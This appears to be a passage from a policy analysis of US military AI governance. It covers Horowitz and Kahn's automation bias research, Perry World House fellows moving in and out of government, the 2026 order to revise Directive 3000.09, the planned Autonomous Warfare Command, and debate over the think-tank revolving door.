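Kahn and colleagues addressed both points in part by repeating the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. This time they counted mistakes, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice themselves. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the survey group. But both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials.

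The cadets' lower rate of automation bias may come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment cannot show this. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the comparison group. The difference in automation bias remained after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI. The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between. The similar rates of rejected advice are perhaps more useful to the Pentagon, because they suggest that training people not to trust a machine blindly will not by itself teach them when to accept its advice.

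The training provision added to the Political Declaration in November 2023 deals with the same problem. It appeared about four months after the paper, while Horowitz was in office. The timing suggests the paper may have influenced it, but psychologists had studied the problem since the 1990s and the military was well aware of the Patriot accidents, so the negotiators could have thought of it without the paper.

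### Kahn's Lawfare article and her ties to Horowitz

In January 2024, Kahn praised the declaration in Lawfare as "a significant, collaborative step" toward international norms, and noted the new material on automation bias. But she also wrote that the declaration could not be the only step, and that the United States had missed an opportunity by not encouraging other countries earlier to adopt policies like its own.

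She did not mention Horowitz or Perry World House in the article. Her author note and her Lawfare contributor page both list her jobs at CSET and the Council on Foreign Relations. There is no evidence that she was working for the Pentagon when she wrote it.

Some readers would probably have wanted to know about the connection. Horowitz was then running FDEC, one of the offices involved in the declaration, and had published the automation bias paper with Kahn less than seven months earlier. If Kahn was the unnamed co-author of the article that Horowitz later credited as an inspiration for the declaration, she was assessing a policy based partly on her work. The connection doesn't make her assessment wrong, but it affects how much weight readers should give it as an independent opinion.

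On the other hand, anyone could look up their joint papers, and author notes usually list jobs rather than co-authors, so Kahn may have just followed the usual format. Still, one sentence would have been enough to mention the joint work, like the one in their 2021 Bulletin article that acknowledged Defense Department funding.

### Other Perry World House fellows in government

At least five other people have held both a Perry World House fellowship and a senior or advisory national security post. All five were visiting fellows, not staff, and none held a government post in Horowitz's office.

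| Person | Role at Perry World House | Government post |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Horowitz | Director | Head of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, then of FDEC |
| Lauren Kahn | Research fellow | Analyst at FDEC, on loan from CSET |
| Erin Simpson | Visiting fellow until March 2022 | Senior advisor on industrial base policy at the Pentagon |
| Bonnie Jenkins | Visiting fellow in 2017 | Under secretary of state for arms control |
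| Tarun Chhabra | Visiting fellow in 2017 | Senior director for technology at the National Security Council |
| Radha Iyengar Plumb | Distinguished visiting fellow, named in 2025 | Chief digital and AI officer at the Pentagon, before the fellowship |
| Aditi Kumar | Distinguished visiting fellow, named in 2025 | Principal deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, before the fellowship |

Simpson's case looks most like a direct move from Penn to the Pentagon. She left Perry World House in March 2022, a month before Horowitz's appointment, and went to work on industrial base policy, which is part of the department's acquisition side. But she was already well qualified. According to Perry World House's *Erin Simpson*, she had advised the international force in Afghanistan, taught at a Marine Corps college and run a company that worked with the military on new technology.

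Jenkins and Chhabra were among the first three fellows in Perry World House's joint program with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. All three had already worked at the State Department or the National Security Council. The Daily Pennsylvanian reported in *Perry World House is bringing three national security experts to campus* that the fellowships lasted three to six months, with about two days a week at Penn.

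Both stayed at Brookings for about four years, until they joined the Biden administration. Brookings lists them among 20 of its foreign policy experts who took government posts, and their ties to it were at least as strong as their ties to Penn. The list also includes Mara Karlin, whom Horowitz reported to, and Leah Dreyfuss, who became a special assistant working on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon. So Horowitz's part of the department also recruited from other think tanks.

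Plumb and Kumar moved in the opposite direction, from the Pentagon to Perry World House. Perry World House (2025) announced their fellowships in March 2025, after both had left the Pentagon, and Horowitz, the institute's faculty director, welcomed them. Their former offices had worked with his on military AI and on Replicator. Kumar was also a Penn graduate. They could bring the institute recent experience of how the Pentagon buys and uses AI, but their earlier work in government is not evidence that Perry World House had influence there.

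## After the Pentagon: careers, policies and criticism since August 2024

Horowitz took over Perry World House again on August 14, 2024. Its announcement quoted him as saying his Pentagon team had worked on many issues "that were a focus of my research" at the institute (Perry World House, 2024). He is now also a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, and WestExec lists him as a senior advisor. He and Kahn have kept publishing together. The Trump administration has ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 and begun to set up a military command for drones.

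### Slow budgets and the nuclear comparison

Horowitz and Kahn wrote a June 2025 op-ed in The National Interest about the Pentagon's budget process. According to CSET, they thought the process kept the armed forces from adopting new technology and buying it in quantity fast enough to deter rising threats. Both had seen the process from inside through FDEC's work on planning and budgets.

Suppose a cheap drone works well in a foreign war just after the Navy has finished its spending plan. The Navy has to wait for the next round, then for Pentagon officials to review the plan and Congress to approve the money. By then the enemy may have learned to jam the drone. But these delays also give officials and Congress time to question a purchase, so a faster process would mean less scrutiny.

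Working in government probably sharpened a view that Horowitz and Kahn already held, since they had written in Defense One about the Pentagon's bureaucratic hurdles before they joined.

Two days after the budget op-ed, they published an article against treating AI like nuclear weapons. Under the nuclear non-proliferation system, most states promise not to build a bomb and inspectors check what they do with nuclear material. According to Kahn's author page on AI Frontiers, an AI policy website, they believed this model inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Horowitz had made a similar point about arms control in 2021, before he took office.

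The comparison still partly holds, because the most advanced AI models depend on scarce chips and large data centers, which inspectors could find more easily than software. Horowitz and Kahn's objection is more convincing for military AI that runs on a small drone.

### Perry World House on the race to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can work with some independence and do a wide range of valuable tasks at least as well as a person. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examined how a race to build AGI, mainly between the United States and China, would affect the risk of war. Perry World House and the research organization RAND commissioned its five papers, and Horowitz was one of the editors.

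The contributors disagreed most sharply about speed. Sarah Kreps thought the greatest danger was a long period before AGI, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage thought speed itself was the danger, because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security. His concern is close to the "race to the bottom" that Horowitz and Scharre described in 2021.

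Kreps's argument works only if rivals are open with each other. The editors asked whether competition makes such openness less likely. It probably does, because a government that believes it is ahead has good reason to hide how it got there.

James Fearon argued that AGI would not end the nuclear stalemate. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its weapons at once, without having rehearsed the attack under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys and move its weapons. He was more worried that AGI could help small groups build biological or chemical weapons. Karl Mueller added that a government might still attack first if it wrongly believed a rival's AGI was about to make its own nuclear weapons useless.

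Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explained why arms control is poorly suited to AI. Nuclear facilities are visible and have few other uses, while military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would have to examine a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. They proposed that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that make military systems recognizable. Their argument gives a fuller reason to doubt the nuclear model than Horowitz and Kahn's one-line thesis, although the cartel would need the same rivals to cooperate.

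In spring 2026, Horowitz examined what leaders believe about a technology in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He describes a "hype period," when people think a technology works better than it does and stop looking for its mistakes. A "trust gap" may follow, when the technology works better than people think. He had studied both errors with Kahn in the automation bias experiment, and in this paper he discusses them in relation to nuclear warning systems.

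He also thinks the danger depends on how sure a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state has time to let people check an alarm, while one that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may be tempted to let a machine respond. He acknowledges there is too little evidence to test this, because militaries have barely begun to put modern AI into their nuclear systems.

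Perry World House held a conference on AI governance on October 6–7, 2025. Henry and Shattuck report in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* that participants found the "AGI race" poorly defined and wanted the United States to put more effort into using the AI it already had, an area where they thought China was ahead. The emphasis on adoption matches Horowitz's work since 2010, and he and Kahn had published an essay, "The Cost of the AGI Delusion," less than two weeks before the conference. AI has advanced very quickly since October 2025, so the case for giving AGI a low priority is now weaker.

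The participants also recommended that allies test military AI together, through groups such as NATO and AUKUS. Horowitz's Pentagon office had handled AUKUS.

### A new order to revise Directive 3000.09

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although the department already had to renew it within ten years. A yearly review is much more likely to keep up with AI.

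The update was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for tighter definitions instead of a complete rewrite. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version since. If it has not, the January 2023 text is still in force.

Nguyen and Horowitz assessed the memo for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz saw "more continuity than change" in it. He approved of its emphasis on a human chain of command and thought it made sense to update the directive because the technology was changing so quickly. Probably drawing on his time in office, he suggested making the text easier for the public to understand, since officials had written it for internal use and outsiders now studied it closely.

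He mainly doubted the people who would carry out the memo. He wrote that the White House had spent 18 months showing that it recognized no limits on presidential power, and that accountability works only if officials respect the checks on them. The privacy group EPIC was harsher, dismissing the memo's promises on civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). But neither he nor EPIC assumed that the administration would keep its promises.

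Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, worried about the short deadline. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on June 12, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to mistaken attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He said an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily built weapon into such an attack so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego asked for answers by June 26.

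Horowitz told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he was less concerned because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That view is hard to reconcile with his and Scharre's 2021 warning that competition could lead militaries to cut testing short. Trump's memo describes such a competition, with rivals deploying military AI and paying little attention to human oversight. Horowitz's earlier argument is therefore a reason to take Gallego's warning seriously.

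A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz had wanted the revision to clear up confusion about the directive, but some evidently remains.

Horowitz wanted Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law. The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment," a phrase from the directive. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. But the draft does not define those levels, so it would turn the directive's vaguest requirement into law without resolving Human Rights Watch's objection.

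Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version would go further in another respect by extending the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change." The directive was written for weapons, but soldiers now also use AI to find targets that a person then attacks. If that person accepts the AI's advice without checking it, the risk of automation bias is similar whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

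Trump's memo also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions." Horowitz asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

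### The Political Declaration and FDEC

Horowitz counted 60 endorsements of the Political Declaration in spring 2026, only two more than in late November 2024. Growth had almost stopped.

It is unclear how the Trump administration regards the declaration, which the June memo does not mention. The memo directs the secretary of state to work with allies on threats from foreign AI, but contains no call for shared rules on military use. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, noted that Biden had pressed for international norms. Since the declaration is not binding, Washington could stop promoting it without formally withdrawing.

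Public sources also do not show whether Horowitz's old office, FDEC, still exists under that name or who leads it. Although requests for weapons reviews go to the policy staff, Senator Gallego sent copies of his letter only to the under secretary for research and engineering and the head of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. This may mean that officials outside the policy staff now have more influence over autonomous weapons, but the list of people copied on one letter is weak evidence.

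### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth has been changing who is responsible for drones. In July 2026 he ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, a type of headquarters that directs forces from more than one service (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would also set up its own command under it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

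A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command and reports directly to Hegseth. Its head, Owen West, is on leave from the Defense Innovation Unit, the organization that ran Replicator. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the schedule that West and his deputy issued on November 30:

- by December 4, 2026, send instructions to the armed forces, including on career fields for robotics
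- by December 31, consult Congress on the command's powers, including powers to buy equipment
- by January 7, 2027, send President Trump a nominee for commander
- by October 1, 2027, have the command ready for its first operations.

The command does not yet exist in law, and Congress has to authorize it. According to the schedule, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

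The command is meant to fix an acquisition system that is too slow for new technology, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Horowitz and Kahn had made much the same complaint about the budget process 15 months earlier. Like the changes Horowitz recommended in his 2010 book, the plan alters units and careers as well as equipment. There is no evidence that either of them influenced the plan. Officials and analysts had complained about slow purchasing for years, and the war in Ukraine had shown what cheap drones could do.

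The plan differs most from Horowitz's work in its priorities. Its mission statement is about building unmanned systems quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, with no reference to testing or human judgment. The command's weapons would still have to go through the reviews in Directive 3000.09, unless the update changes them.

### The argument over the revolving door

Critics of the "revolving door" object to people moving back and forth between government and the organizations that try to influence it, partly because officials and outside experts can come to share the same assumptions. Henry and Shattuck's citations are some evidence of this. They cite four Foreign Affairs articles for their claim that the United States leads in developing AI but lags in adopting it. At least three of the articles have an author who had worked at the Pentagon: Paul Scharre, Horowitz himself, and Colin Kahl,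 who created Horowitz's first office. Horowitz wrote his with Radha Iyengar Plumb, the Pentagon's former AI chief, a month after Perry World House announced her fellowship.

The conference report also repeats the Pentagon's reason for preferring human "judgment" to "control," that no such standard of control exists for other weapons. But it calls human judgment "under-specified" and warns that a person overloaded with a machine's results "becomes a rubber stamp." The directive's critics make similar points. The RAND papers also include direct disagreement, so these experts don't hold a single view despite their common background.

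Critics have also questioned how much influence donors such as Open Philanthropy gain by paying for think tanks and AI policy fellowships. The charity provided CSET's founding grant, and Kreps and colleagues list it among the donors to RAND's AGI program, along with Good Ventures and the investor Jaan Tallinn. RAND says its donors have no influence over findings.

Several of these donors are known for their concern about catastrophic risks from AI, but in 2025 Horowitz and Kahn argued against stressing AGI and against strict international controls. One would expect the opposite if the donors had bought their conclusions. Donors may have more influence over which questions researchers study, because a program on the geopolitics of AGI will produce papers on AGI whatever its researchers conclude.

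Donors also give institutes a reason to claim influence. Carnegie Corporation of New York helped pay for the conference, and the resulting report lists the Political Declaration as evidence of the institute's impact. According to the report, the declaration "emerged out of conversations" from Perry World House research. Horowitz had only called an article one inspiration for the declaration, and much of its wording came from Pentagon principles.

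Consulting after leaving office raises a different problem, since a firm can sell a former official's knowledge and contacts to companies that want government business. WestExec puts Horowitz's former Pentagon title directly under his name but does not say which clients he advises. His biography for a congressional advisory commission, USCC's *Dr. Michael C. Horowitz*, lists his posts at Penn and the Council but not WestExec, and the short biography attached to his comments on Trump's memo does not mention the firm either. WestExec's page is undated, so he may not have been working there when those biographies were written. There is no evidence that consulting has affected his views, or that he or Kahn broke any rule. A list of his clients would help readers judge his comments on military contracts.

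Defenders of the revolving door reply that the government needs people who understand both AI and defense, and that few do. The Trump administration evidently agrees, although it criticizes its predecessors' AI policies. In its June memo, it tells agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and calls for a reserve of outside AI experts who can help when needed.

By contrast, the Pentagon reportedly suspended participation in think tank events in 2025 and restricted university fellowships in 2026. It is unclear how much these decisions affected Penn, Georgetown or the Council. Fewer meetings would make it harder for officials to hear from outside experts, including those who disagree with them.

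Ethics rules, the usual response to worries about private gain, covered Kahn's assignment, and federal law limits how former senior officials may lobby their old departments. Neither stops a former official from assessing a policy he helped to write. Horowitz's biography at the Council listed his Pentagon posts but not his part in revising the directive, though NOTUS did mention it.

Defenders also argue that government work tests academic ideas. Horowitz has written about budgets and the directive with knowledge few academics have, but his years in office did not test the autonomous incidents agreement. He was still recommending it in spring 2026, and suggested that it could build on existing US-China talks about incidents at sea.
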